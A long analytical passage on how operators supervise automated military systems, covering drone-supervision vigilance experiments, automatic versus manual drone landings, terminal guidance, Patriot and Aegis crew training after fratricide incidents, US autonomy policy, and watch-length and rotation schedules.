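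Bainbridge's argument explains drone crews' boredom better than their exhaustion. Automation lets a drone stay in the air longer than any crew could, but the Air Force decided how many crews would share the work. A crew worn out by night shifts would probably react slowly with any equipment.

### Distraction in the laboratory

For *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (2010), Christin Hart, a student of Mary Cummings at MIT, designed a four-hour mission with very little to do. Each participant supervised four simulated vehicles that planned their own routes. The participant chose areas to search, labeled any targets the vehicles found and approved each shot. There were only four targets, and a new one became detectable each hour. The computer also prompted the participant for a decision on its plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants sat three to a room, each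 with a separate mission, and could talk, eat, read or use the internet. Of the 39 participants, 30 produced usable data.

The required work took 1.9% of their time, but they spent 11.4% of their time using the controls. This share hardly depended on how often the computer prompted them, so they seem to have made work for themselves. Video recordings showed that they gave the mission their full attention for 34% of the time, did something else while watching for 22%, and ignored the screen for 44%. Full attention fell over the first three hours and then leveled off.

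People who used the controls more found and destroyed targets faster, but their vehicles were worse at tracking targets. Each additional percentage point of time spent on the controls was associated with a drop of about 0.6 percentage points in the share of time that targets were tracked. Hart attributes this to people interrupting a task that the automation did better alone. The experiment did not assign people to use the controls more or less, so the link may have other causes.

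The highest scorer gave the mission her full attention 75% of the time. The runner-up did almost as well, although he ignored the mission 37% of the time, much of it during a two-hour political argument. He turned back to the screen about 42 times an hour. *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues, 2013) appears to report the same experiment with somewhat different figures. It reports that four of the five top performers were distracted more than a third of the time, and concludes that people can manage distraction by switching their attention efficiently.

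That conclusion depends on how quickly the mission can go wrong. Someone who looks back 42 times an hour looks about every 86 seconds, which is often enough when a new target appears once an hour. In air defense, Patriot's review period of 30 seconds or less could pass between two looks. A drone crew watching a house could also miss someone walking to a car and driving away. The runner-up is also only one case, and other people who were distracted did badly.

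Hart compared the results with ten-minute sessions of a much busier version of the mission. The quiet sessions produced both the best and the worst scores. More than a third of the participants destroyed both hostile targets, but five destroyed neither in four hours. The two kinds of session also differed in length and number of targets, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of workload. But if quiet work does make performance vary more, some crews could perform very poorly even when the average is acceptable.

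Mkrtchyan and colleagues then tried to encourage the runner-up's habit in everyone. Nine MIT students each completed two four-hour sessions, one with chimes that became more and less frequent over time. The chimes gave no overall benefit, and some participants found them confusing because they were already watching. The students gave the mission their full attention 64% of the time and were distracted for only 12%. They may have been unusually attentive, since they scored low on a test of boredom proneness and received $400 for the two sessions, compared with $125 for one session in Hart's experiment. The chimes may have helped the most distracted student, who followed them to some extent, but he scored higher in his session without them.

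The chimes sounded on a schedule, unlike Mackworth's single telephone message, which did help. They carried no information about the mission, so an attentive operator had good reason to ignore them.

### Landing by hand and by computer

People and automation can be compared at the task of landing drones, because the US Air Force had pilots land its Predators while the Army used software to land some of its drones. In 2009 John Young, the Pentagon's outgoing chief weapons buyer, criticized the Air Force for not doing the same. According to Route Fifty's *Control systems cited in unmanned aerial vehicle crashes* (2009), the Air Force had lost 65 of its 195 Predators in serious accidents since 1994. Investigators attributed 36% of the losses to human error, and 15% of the accidents happened during landing.

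On those figures, about 10 of the 65 losses happened during landing, so automatic landing could have prevented at most that many. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Young expected automatic landing and better ground stations together to reduce losses by 25%, or about 16 aircraft. Much of that reduction would therefore have had to come from the ground stations.

The Army's system used a small radar beside the runway to track a transponder on the aircraft. Software sent speed, pitch and roll commands to keep the aircraft on its approach path. If a gust pushed it too far off, the software broke off the landing and brought the aircraft around for another try. A manager at AAI, the company that made the ground stations, told Route Fifty that the system had completed more than 100,000 missions and that he remembered very few landing incidents it had caused.

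Accident records from two Army drones allow a closer comparison. *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (Kevin Williams, 2004) reviewed 32 accidents involving the Hunter, which a pilot lands by hand, and 24 involving the Shadow, which lands itself. Human factors contributed to 15 of the Hunter accidents (47%) but only 5 of the Shadow accidents (21%). In about seven of those 15 Hunter accidents, the pilot had difficulty landing, and in three the pilot made an error during takeoff.

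The Hunter was especially awkward to land because its pilot stood beside the runway with a control box like those used for model aircraft, and left and right on the controls were reversed when the aircraft flew toward the pilot. The comparison is therefore between automation and a poor way of landing by hand. A better control station might have prevented some of the accidents.

The two aircraft also differed in size and mission, and the Shadow took off from a launcher, which removed the chance of pilot error at takeoff. Williams gives no flight hours, so the figures don't show how often each drone crashed. The Shadow's automatic landing system also had failures. But the two aircraft had similar numbers of accidents with no human-factors cause (17 for the Hunter and 19 for the Shadow), so more frequent equipment failures are less likely to explain the Shadow's lower percentage.

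Comparing the Predator with the Army's drones is even harder. A Pentagon spokesman said there were no Army data comparable to Young's figures, and the Army's version of the Predator was not yet ready for combat. Air & Space Forces Magazine adds that the Predator had no automatic landing system available at the time, and that the delay on the satellite link had been a leading contributor to its landing accidents. The Air Force reduced those accidents by stationing pilots near the runway to land the aircraft manually over a direct radio link, which removed much of the difficulty.

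Inadequate training is a rival explanation. A lieutenant colonel who studied Predator accidents attributed 71% of those between 2003 and 2006 to human factors and said, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, that the Air Force had sent pilots to war with "the bare minimum training required". Army drones still had accidents despite automatic landing. The U.S. Army's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety* reports that accident rates for the Shadow and the Gray Eagle, the Army's version of the Predator, rose between fiscal years 2019 and 2021, and that equipment failures caused most drone accidents.

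### Who still knows how to land

Stationing landing crews near the runway also concentrates landing practice among a few pilots. If a base keeps 10 drones in the air at all times and each flight lasts 20 hours, there are 12 landings a day. Four landing pilots would each perform three a day, while 100 mission pilots sharing those landings would each perform one about every eight days.

If software takes over the landings and the four pilots remain as a backup, they lose nearly all of this practice, and pilots who join later might never develop the skill. With one failure in 1,000 landings, the group would have to land a drone by hand about every 83 days, and each pilot about every 333 days. At the 180-day decay rate used earlier for illustration, a pilot would have about 16% of the skill left after that gap.

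The Shadow's designers avoided this problem by not relying on a manual landing. Williams notes that the crew in its ground station could not see the aircraft as it landed, either directly or through its camera, so they could hardly have flown the landing themselves. They had to wait for an observer outside to report that it had touched down before they could stop the engine. If an approach went badly, the system tried again automatically. Bainbridge was content to leave such a process to the machine. But a second attempt won't help if the landing system itself has failed.

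### Software that flies the last stretch

Small attack drones raise a similar question about skill in the last seconds of flight. In Ukraine, the pilot typically watches the drone's video through goggles and steers it into the target. The radio link often fails just before impact, because jammers tend to be near likely targets and hills and buildings block the signal once the drone drops low.

Terminal guidance lets software fly this last stretch. The pilot brings the drone to the area, finds a target and marks it on the video. The software follows the marked object from frame to frame and steers the drone toward it, so the attack can continue if the link fails. In effect, the drone is in semi-automatic mode until the pilot authorizes the attack, after which the pilot may be unable to stop it.

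Interceptor drones, which chase other drones, can use the same method for a different reason. If an interceptor is closing on its target at 20 meters per second, and the video delay and the pilot's reaction together take 0.4 seconds, the gap will shrink by 8 meters before a correction takes effect. Onboard software doesn't have to wait for the link, so it can correct the drone's course much later in the approach.

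How much terminal guidance has improved hit rates in Ukraine is uncertain, because the gain depends on who is flying and how much jamming there is. Let r be the chance that the pilot reaches and finds the target, ℓ the chance that the link lasts until impact, h the chance that the pilot hits the target if it does, and g the chance that the software hits it. The chance of success is

rℓh when the pilot flies the last stretch, and rg when the software does.

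The table uses invented values. An expert reaches and finds the target 90% of the time and, if the link holds, hits it 80% of the time. For a novice, the figures are 60% and 30%. The link lasts until impact in 50% of attacks with jamming and 95% of attacks without it. The software hits 70% of the targets marked for it.

| | Flown by hand, jamming | Flown by hand, no jamming | Terminal guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
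| Expert | 36% | 68% | 63% |
| Novice | 9% | 17% | 42% |

The same terminal guidance software would raise the hit rate from 9% to 42% in a test with novices under jamming, but slightly lower it in a test with experts and no jamming. A developer's figure for the improvement therefore means little unless the developer also reports how good the pilots were and how strong the jamming was.

Under jamming, a novice with guidance does better than an expert flying by hand, so a unit short of pilots has a strong reason to shorten its training course. It could mainly cut the time spent learning to fly the final approach. The expert still has an advantage of 63% to 42%, all of which comes from reaching and finding the target, so a course that also cut navigation and target recognition would result in fewer hits.

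The shorter course also leaves pilots without practice at taking over from the software. If smoke or trees make the software lose the target while the link is working, the pilot has to finish the attack by hand, and an unpracticed novice would hit far less often than an expert. As with the automatic landings, how much this matters depends on whether the unit intends to rely on the pilot as a backup. If it can simply send another drone, the hand-flying skill may not be worth the training time.

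### When the link fails

Bainbridge assumed that operators could reach the controls when they were needed. They might be out of practice or badly informed, but the plant would still respond to them. When jamming cuts the link to a drone, the automation is in charge because even a fully alert and skilled pilot can't take over.

When a large drone loses contact with its crew, it follows a routine set in advance, but this routine can also fail. Route Fifty reports that in September 2009 the Air Force lost control of a Reaper over Afghanistan, and the aircraft did not go into its failsafe mode and had to be shot down. The crew's flying skill could not help at that point. Human skill could have helped only before takeoff, in setting and testing the routine.

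A crew that expects to lose contact with an attack drone must decide before launch, or at the latest before the link fails, where the drone may fly, what it may attack and whether it should carry on, return or destroy itself. These decisions depend on predicting what will happen rather than reacting to it, and a pilot who is good at steering may be bad at making them.

The time between the last human look and the impact matters a great deal. Suppose there is a 5% chance per minute that something makes the attack wrong, such as civilians arriving or friendly troops capturing the vehicle. If t is the number of minutes since the crew last saw the target, the chance that the attack is still right is roughly

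exp(−0.05t).

The chance that the attack is still justified is about 99% after 10 seconds, 61% after 10 minutes and 22% after half an hour. If a wrongful attack would do four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the crew should let the drone continue only while the chance is above 80%, which is about four and a half minutes. Terminal guidance over the last 10 seconds easily meets this threshold, but a drone that searches on its own for half an hour does not, unless it can check whether the attack is still justified.

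The software may also mistake one object for another. A 2026 paper by ARI, a group that wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, warns that systems trained on examples can be wrong with high confidence in places unlike those in their training data. In its example, a model trained on overhead images of Houston would perform poorly on images of Russia or Germany. A pilot watching the video might notice the mistake, but can't see the video once the link is lost.

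ARI argues that lost communications provide both the strongest case for autonomy and one of the strongest reasons to fear it, since nobody can recall the weapon. This is right, but ARI's proposed remedy does not fit the case well. It wants the law to guarantee a person at least 5 seconds to decide before an autonomous attack, with exceptions for some defensive systems. That time would help only if it came before the link failed, while the person could still stop the drone, and even then the 5-second minimum is shorter than the 8 seconds estimated earlier for a prepared veto.

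Losing the video link before impact can also stop a crew from learning from its results. Unless another drone films the attack, the crew may not find out whether the drone missed, hit the wrong vehicle or succeeded, and could repeat bad settings on the next flight.

### One operator, many drones

Supervising more drones might relieve boredom, but an operator dividing an hour equally among 20 drones could watch each for only three minutes. The required work in Hart's experiment took less than 2% of a person's time for four vehicles, and would take only about 9% for 20 if it grew in proportion. But that average does not show how often several drones would need help at once.

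Suppose each drone needs help 2% of the time, independently of the others. If an operator supervises four drones and one needs help, there is a 6% chance that at least one other does too. With 20 drones, the chance is 32%, even though the operator is busy less than half the time on average.

Drones on the same mission are likely to have problems at the same time, because a jammer or a change in the weather can affect all of them. If an operator takes 10 seconds to work out what a drone is doing and 20 seconds to correct it, the last of 20 drones will wait nine and a half minutes for help to begin. At 50 meters per second, it will have flown 28.5 kilometers by then. If the link is lost completely, the operator cannot help.

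The computer can avoid some of these collisions by spacing out its requests. Hart describes an earlier experiment in which the computer prompted 33 people to review its plans every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Those who kept to the computer's schedule performed better than those who replanned when they liked. But at the slowest rate, even people who usually followed the prompts replanned more often than prompted, so giving operators less to do did not keep them from interfering.

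Decisions that can wait, such as where to search next, can be spaced out. But when several drones find targets at the same moment and each attack needs approval, the operator must either approve the attacks quickly with little checking or let some targets escape. A second operator could share the work, but one who joined only when the requests began to pile up would first have to learn what each drone had been doing.

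## Training and practice in manual mode

An operator who has to take over needs recent practice, whether they have just joined the crew or have been watching all along. Bainbridge's simplest suggestion is to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. If managers find that idea laughable, she adds, they must provide simulator practice instead. Manual control may only reduce efficiency somewhat in a chemical plant, but on a live missile battery it could let an attacker through or endanger a friendly aircraft, so much of a missile crew's practice has to happen elsewhere.

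### What a simulator can teach

The skill being taught determines how realistic a simulator must be. Bainbridge thought that a very primitive one could teach the basic behavior of a process, and that simple pictures could teach operators to recognize some faults from the steady readings on a panel. To learn faults that show up as changes over time, operators need a moving simulation. Only a high-fidelity simulator can teach accurate fast reactions, and she considered it a necessary cost for any job that depends on such reactions.

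By that reasoning, a missile crew could learn to judge doubtful tracks on a laptop that replays recorded air traffic, but it would need the switches, screens and radio calls of the real shelter to practice making a veto within 8 seconds.

A simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge wanted training for extreme situations to focus on general strategies rather than specific responses. An instructor can surprise trainees with rare events and make them work out a solution from the information they have. Bainbridge thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence. Written procedures can't cover every case, so operators must notice when a procedure doesn't fit and fill the gap.

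Even surprises lose their training value if instructors repeat them. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, warn that once an abnormal event enters the training program, crews may come to treat it as another known fault with a known answer. A crew that has practiced the two 2003 shootings many times may recognize those events without handling different ones any better. Hawley and his colleagues also estimate that a scenario loses its training value after about three uses with the same group, because trainees recognize it and try to beat the exercise.

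### Ten minutes of manual control

Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested something close to Bainbridge's first suggestion in 1996. Their participants completed three half-hour sessions of a flight simulation, keeping a marker on target and managing fuel while automation monitored the engine instruments. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine task for ten minutes. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly took it over. For the comparison groups, the task stayed automated throughout.

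All the groups were poor at detecting the automation's failures during the first 40 minutes. The two groups that then had ten minutes of manual control detected significantly more of them afterward.

The experiment lasted an hour and a half, so it does not show whether ten minutes of manual work would help through a 12-hour shift. It also does not explain why the manual work helped. Participants may have learned more about the engine task, or the change may have drawn their attention back to it, as Mackworth's telephone message did. Either way, the result is about monitoring and does not show that ten minutes a day can preserve a difficult skill.

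More involvement can also make performance worse. Bainbridge describes a 1980 study by Ephrath in which people did worse with a computer's help, because they made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their work. A missile crew that labeled every track by hand and also checked the computer's labels could have the same problem in a heavy raid.

### Letting trainees see the automation fail

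Another remedy is to let trainees experience the automation's errors before they have to rely on it. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested this with 24 people who ran a simulated process plant with a computerized aid that diagnosed faults. Some participants met wrong diagnoses during training, while others only learned that the aid could be wrong. Those who had seen it fail checked more of the relevant readings before accepting its advice, but many still did not check everything they should have. Because there were so few participants, the experiment provides better evidence about how much people check than about how often they go wrong.

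This result seems to conflict with Bainbridge's warning that operators will stop trusting a computer if someone makes it fail more often. But Bahner and her colleagues introduced the failures in training, to reduce excessive trust. The warning applies mainly to equipment that a crew depends on during a real watch, when a crew that knows some of the errors are fake may start to dismiss the real ones.

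Hawley and colleagues recommend that crews adjust their trust in the automation to the situation. Crews should learn how reliable it is, what makes it fail, and when failure is likely, because a general lesson that the machine can be wrong is not very useful. This requires developers to test the system until they find its limits and then to be "brutally honest" about them. The Army did not pass such knowledge on to its Patriot crews before the 2003 shootings. Hawley and colleagues doubt that even well-prepared operators could always adjust their trust in time.

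Soldiers may overestimate how well warnings protect them. The Patriot soldiers whom Drzymala and colleagues interviewed rated the potential harm of automation bias at only 3.0 out of 8 on average. Most said the Army had stressed the consequences so strongly that they would not simply go along with the system. More experienced soldiers thought operators could still rely on it too much in other ways. Laboratory studies have found that instructions alone do not prevent automation bias, so the soldiers' confidence is weak evidence that the problem has gone.

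### Inserted targets

Airport security uses artificial targets. In a method called threat image projection, software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. The screener then learns that the item was artificial, whether or not they spotted it. Screeners get more targets and more feedback this way, and supervisors get a record of how many each person catches.

Rarity is a problem in this kind of work because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 by having volunteers search for tools in images resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

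In an earlier example, an operator who made as few mistakes as possible caught about 1% of the computer's errors when only one label in 100,000 was wrong. If artificial errors raised the error rate to one label in 20, the same operator would catch about 70% of them, but would also challenge about 0.65% of correct labels, up from almost none. A needless challenge at an airport means searching another bag, but in air defense it could delay a shot at a real missile.

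Trainers would also need to insert different things for screeners and air defense crews. An artificial bomb in a bag tests whether the screener can find it, and the X-ray machine still works normally. In air defense the radar and computer find the tracks, so an extra hostile track would mostly test whether the crew follows the procedure. To practice catching mislabeled aircraft, crews need wrong labels, which on a live console would be the artificial failures that Bainbridge warned against. A fake hostile track could also set off a real launch if the battery were in automatic mode.

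Another experiment by Wolfe and colleagues suggests a safer method. They gave people short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback. The participants then stayed more willing to report targets through a long period with few targets and no feedback. A missile crew could practice this way on a separate trainer before its shift, so no one would have to add false tracks to the live display. It is unknown whether the benefit would last through a night watch.

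### Rote drills

Before 2003, Patriot crews practiced "rote drills" that neglected what the Army's board of inquiry called "the exercise of high-level judgment". Hawley and colleagues trace this to how the Army analyzed the job. Setting up a launcher is a fixed sequence, so a unit can list the steps, time them and count mistakes. In an air battle, the next step depends on what the crew sees, and several sequences can lead to the same result. An operator could therefore pass every separate task and still be "clueless", as Hawley and colleagues put it, about fighting the battle.

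Hawley adds that drilled operators become brittle in the same way as the software, handling familiar situations well and unusual ones badly. The crew and the software are then likely to fail on the same track, which is a serious problem because the crew's main purpose is to catch the software's mistakes.

Drills are still useful for quick responses such as a prepared veto, but crews also need to practice judging when to use those responses.

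Hawley's best-known conclusion is that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". If a crew in semi-automatic mode approves every target the computer proposes, human approval adds only a delay. Training has to teach crews to tell wrong proposals from correct ones, not just to object more often. Suppose a computer proposes 1,000 engagements, of which 20 are wrong. A crew that objects to 5% of them at random stops 1 wrong shot and 49 right ones. A crew that recognizes 80% of the wrong ones and objects to 1% of the others stops 16 wrong shots and about 10 right ones. A good test of a crew therefore has to include both correct and wrong proposals, and count both the wrong ones the crew approves and the correct ones it rejects.

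Feedback has to cover reasons as well as results, because a crew that holds fire on a friendly aircraft for the wrong reason may fire on the next friendly aircraft. Hawley and colleagues observed that much training within units was more like free play, with crews working through a scenario without close supervision. They wanted expert instructors to explain why each decision was good or bad.

Hawley is skeptical about how much training can achieve. By 2017, he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for supervising an automated weapon system, and he said it was in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise complex automation reliably.

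### What the Army changed

According to Hawley, the most important change after 2003 was the Army's acceptance that Patriot is not always right. The Army added oversight of engagement decisions, trained crews on incidents like the 2003 shootings, and taught them how to query the system to confirm or reject its labels.

But it mostly added these lessons to the old courses, without making training much longer. Hawley reports that similar incidents still occurred in later operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script. That suggests crews had learned about the errors of 2003 but not how to handle unfamiliar ones, although the tests used new software, which may have had its own faults.

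The time allowed for training had been short compared with similar jobs. Hawley and colleagues collected these estimates in 2006.

| Job | Time to qualify |
|---|---|
| US Patriot fire control officer | About 8 months |
| US Patriot enlisted operator | About 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot fire control officer | At least 31 months |
| US air traffic controller for long-distance flights | 28 to 40 months |

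The US figures are minimums based on conversations with experts. More than half of the enlisted operators' 19-week course covered maintenance, and the Israeli figure includes long periods of ordinary work in a unit. Hawley and colleagues do not claim that either longer program is the right length or compare how well the graduates perform. Still, differences in counting alone cannot explain a gap this large.

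It is unclear how the Army certifies Patriot crews today. In 2019 Drzymala and colleagues found that training and evaluation still treated operating the system mainly as following procedures. Evaluators often judged an exercise by its outcome, such as whether the crew destroyed a missile or avoided a fratricide. Soldiers said they needed a lot more training after certification to learn to interpret what the system was doing, and that they learned much of this by studying on their own during deployments.

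Drzymala and colleagues recommended teaching operators why the system behaves as it does, and measuring the skills behind a good result as well as the result. They also noted that sustained watching is hard to train at home, because crews seldom monitor the system for long periods until they deploy. A two-hour simulator session full of attacks would not provide that practice.

### What the Navy changed

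The Navy reconsidered its training after the *Vincennes* shooting in 1988. According to Hawley and colleagues, researchers concluded after more than ten years of work that Aegis crews needed to learn to adapt their decisions to ambiguous situations and to train as teams. Yet investigators of the 2024 *Gettysburg* shooting blamed poor teamwork. Some of that poor teamwork was between ships, so training one ship's crew well would not have been enough.

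A Navy officer told TWZ that the service had since started 15 initiatives across its combat training organization. TWZ does not list them, and their value is hard to judge from their number alone. The investigation's findings suggest judging them partly by whether ships practice again with their strike group after time apart, whether junior sailors practice challenging a captain's decision, and whether crews sometimes lose IFF or Link 16 without warning during an exercise. Airlines use a similar approach, called crew resource management, to teach crews to share information and speak up about errors.

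### What US policy requires

The US Department of Defense sets out its policy on such weapons in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous functions, so it applies to Patriot in either mode. It requires training that teaches operators and commanders what a system's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes. The services must review that training periodically. The directive does not set a number of hours, a pass mark or a minimum amount of manual practice.

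Such a general rule can have little effect. Hawley writes that air defense systems operated for about 20 years under a similar requirement for "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined. In his experience, officials considered it met even when the crew was little more than "a warm body" at the console. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has said little about how it applies Directive 3000.09, so it is hard to tell whether the directive has worked better.

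The rules may also be changing. On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending on July 24, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it since. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, this is the first time the directive has had a fixed schedule for revision.

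Yearly reviews could help crews if each software change led to a change in their training. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked what safeguards would apply if a revision shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to use their judgment. Shorter testing would weaken training, because instructors can't teach crews about faults that nobody has found.

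Under a separate memorandum on defenses against drones, the Pentagon will not count delivery of a system as a success unless operators have the training to use it lawfully and safely, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memorandum also aims to cut some approvals to days or weeks. The Pentagon later issued a corrected copy (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). If crews need months of training, faster approval will get the weapon to them before they are ready, unless their training starts earlier.

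### When manual practice is unsafe

Manual practice on a live watch removes some of the protection that automation provides. Suppose a crew turned off automatic engagement for ten minutes in every 12-hour shift. If attacks came at random, about 1.4% of them would arrive during practice, and the chance that at least one of 11 attacks did so would be 14%. The crew could still fire by hand, but might be too slow against a ballistic missile that left it only 7 seconds to act. An enemy who noticed the pattern could also time an attack for the practice period.

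Manual identification is dangerous in a different way, because every track starts as unknown and the computer may engage unknown tracks under "weapons free". If a crew practiced manual identification with automatic engagement still on, the computer could fire at a friendly aircraft before someone labeled it. Under "weapons tight", friendly aircraft would be safer, but the computer would not fire at an attacker until someone had labeled it hostile.

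Operators can also make mistakes when they change modes. Some soldiers told Drzymala and colleagues that losing track of the mode could lead to fratricide, and an operator may forget to return to the correct mode after adjusting a setting. The second 2003 shooting showed that putting launchers on standby is not enough to make practice safe.

A battery should practice with its real controls only when another unit is covering its area and its own launchers cannot fire. The battalion should know when practice starts and ends, and a second person should check every setting before the battery goes back on watch. A battery with no other unit to cover for it should use a simulator.

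### A practice plan for one battery

The following plan combines these remedies. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and the times are rough estimates.

| How often | What the crew does | Equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Each shift, 10 minutes | Identify recorded tracks before seeing the computer's labels, then compare | A separate screen with no link to the weapon |
| Each week, 2 hours | Judge 100 labels, 20 of them wrong, with immediate feedback, then run two scenarios with unannounced faults | Simulator |
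| Every six weeks, one day | Practice manual identification and mode changes with battalion and an aviation unit, while IFF or a data link fails | Linked simulators, or the real controls under the conditions above |
| Every six months | Face new scenarios and explain each decision to outside evaluators | Simulator |

The six-week interval is based on the earlier example, in which a crew's skill fell to 80% of its original level after about 40 days. The ten-minute exercise keeps manual work off the live console, but this may lose some of the benefit that Parasuraman and his colleagues found when people briefly took over the real task.

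The weekly exercise would also make a decline easier to see. Over 13 weeks a crew would face 260 wrong labels. If it caught about 70% of them, the battery would know the crew's detection rate to within about 6 percentage points. The rate on a quiet watch would probably be lower, because errors are much rarer then.

Writing the scenarios would take a lot of work. A crew that runs two scenarios a week, new or reused, completes 104 runs a year. If each scenario can be used three times, every crew needs about 35 new ones a year. Several crews could share them if they did not tell each other what to expect. Real near misses would be a good source. Hawley and colleagues point out that nuclear submarine crews and air traffic controllers study near misses for signs of trouble, and a battery could turn each track that its computer mislabeled into an exercise.

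The plan gives each operator about 200 hours of practice a year over 180 shifts, not counting the evaluations. Hawley and colleagues cite an estimate by the psychologist Donald Norman that reaching entry-level expertise in a complex job takes at least 5,000 hours of practice. At that rate, it would take 25 years. The plan could maintain the skill of an operator who already had it, but a new operator would need much more training first.

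## Crew rotation, watch length and time in the job

A trained operator's performance on a given night also depends on the duty roster, which determines how long each watch lasts, how much the crew sleeps and how experienced the people at the console are.

If attention to a quiet display fails after about half an hour, as Bainbridge reports, operators should change places often. But she also reports that plant operators came in 15 to 30 minutes early to learn what the process was doing. Each new operator needs that time too, which is a reason to change operators less often.

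### What a short watch costs

Suppose an incoming operator sits beside the outgoing one for S minutes and then takes over for a watch of W minutes. The average number of operators per console is

1 + S/W.

| Length of watch | Handovers per day | Operators per console, 15 minutes of shadowing | Operators per console, 30 minutes of shadowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 48 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 2 hours | 12 | 1.13 | 1.25 |
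| 4 hours | 6 | 1.06 | 1.13 |

With 15 minutes of shadowing per watch, staffing one console for a day takes 36 hours of work on half-hour watches and 25.5 hours on four-hour watches, so the shorter watch requires about 41% more work.

The extra work improves detection only slightly. Suppose an operator detects 85% of signals at first, 80% after 15 minutes and 75% from 35 minutes on, roughly in line with Teichner's average decline. The operator would then detect about 80% over a half-hour watch and 76% over a four-hour watch. These averages assume that the operator starts fresh, but someone who has shadowed for 15 minutes has already been looking at the screen for that long. If shadowing tires people as quickly as watching, the averages are 77% and 75%. It probably tires them less, because they are asking questions and learning something new.

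Frequent handovers also give the crew more chances to lose information. If each handover has a 2% chance of dropping a particular fact, such as the return route of a damaged aircraft, the chance of losing it within a day is 62% with 48 handovers and 11% with six.

Operators can lose track of equipment faults at a handover as easily as they lose track of aircraft. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) cites an account of the Navy's investigation according to which the cruiser's identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average. That would be nearly two new faults in a four-hour watch. The account doesn't show that a handover was the reason the watch did not know IFF was out, but a written list of current faults, which both operators read through together, would be a simple precaution.

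### Changing one person or one job at a time

A crew can partly avoid this problem by replacing its members one at a time. If the three operators in a Patriot control station work four-hour watches and one of them leaves every 80 minutes, the two who stay have already been there for 80 and 160 minutes, so someone who knows the situation is always present. This staggered relief takes no more staff than replacing the whole crew at once, because each person still shadows once per watch.

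It means 18 small handovers a day instead of six large ones, and the crew is never a fixed team. That could be a serious drawback if it leaves people working with strangers. Keeping everyone in the same order on the roster would limit the problem, because each operator would always overlap with the same few people.

The crew can also swap roles during a watch. Every half-hour, the operator following the tracks could change places with the one handling the radio or checking the launchers. The new watcher has heard the same reports, so the swap needs little or no shadowing. But Helton and Russell found that complete rest restored attention better than a different watching task did, so swapping one screen for another may achieve little. During a swap, each person may also think the other is responsible for stopping a launch, so they should say aloud who has that job. Staggered relief and role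 swapping both seem sensible for missile crews, but the case for them here rests on reasoning, not a trial.

Role swapping works only if each operator is qualified in every role. The Army is broadening Patriot soldiers' jobs differently, by merging specialties. *Army consolidates air and missile defense roles into new MOS* (Terrill, 2026) gives October 1, 2026, as the new specialty's official start date. *US Army Announces Job Specialty Changes Affecting Air Defense* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes the specialty as combining the soldiers who operate and maintain Patriot's fire control equipment with those who do the same for its launchers. It warns that each soldier now has "double the cognitive workload" and that burnout is already a serious concern among air defenders.

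"Double" is not a measurement, and the two jobs probably overlap. But if soldiers have to split the same amount of practice time between two skills, each skill gets less. In the earlier example of a skill that decays over 180 days, a soldier who practiced every 40 days kept at least 80% of it. Practicing every 80 days would let it fall to 64%. The Army is also merging its drone operators with its drone repairers, but drones have become simpler in a way that Patriot has not. Small Wars Journal notes that one soldier can both fly and maintain most small drones, which was not true of the larger Shadow.

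### Tired for an hour or tired for a month

Mackworth's participants recovered completely after half an hour's rest, but lost sleep builds up over days and a short break does not make up for it. If three people took half-hour turns around the clock, each would have an hour off between turns, but none of them would sleep properly. Short turns at the screen therefore have to fit inside a longer shift that leaves one long period for sleep.

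The US Navy has tried to improve its sailors' sleep since 2017, when the destroyers USS *Fitzgerald* and USS *John S. McCain* were in separate collisions that killed 17 sailors. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports that the Navy found overwork, fatigue and poor training had contributed to the collisions. According to Naval Surface Force Atlantic, the surface fleet issued an instruction on fatigue in 2017 and updated it in December 2020. The instruction directs ships toward watch schedules that fit the body's 24-hour clock.

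The U.S. Navy gives two examples of schedules that let a sailor stand watch at the same times every day. With four groups of watchkeepers, sailors can work three hours on and nine off, and with three groups, four on and eight off. Both patterns repeat every 12 hours. A pattern of five hours on and ten off repeats every 15 hours, so a sailor who starts a watch at midnight would start the next at 3 p.m. and the one after that at 6 a.m., and could never get into a regular pattern of night sleep.

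The review *Circadian misalignment on submarines and other non-24-h environments* links schedules that do not fit a 24-hour day to lost sleep, fatigue and changes in vigilance. It describes a study by Naitoh and colleagues in which the normal daily rise and fall in how active and happy submariners felt disappeared during a ten-week patrol. The Naval Postgraduate School says numerous studies of surface ships have found less stress and better readiness, morale and productivity with 24-hour schedules. The school has helped the Navy introduce these schedules, so it is not neutral.

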